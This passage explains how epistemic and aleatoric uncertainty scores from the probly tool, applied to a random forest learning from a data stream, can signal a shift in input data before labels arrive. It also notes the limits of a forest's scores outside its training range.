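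The data can also change while the model stays the same, and uncertainty scores may help detect this before any labels arrive. In one illustration, Hofman and colleagues applied *probly* to a random forest that kept learning from a stream of data. When the inputs shifted abruptly to a new region, the epistemic estimate rose briefly, then fell as the forest learned about that region. The aleatoric estimate stayed high because the new region was noisier. The initial rise alone would give an operator reason to collect labels. But the scores can only warn of a change if they respond to unfamiliar inputs, and a forest's scores may not do so outside the training range.
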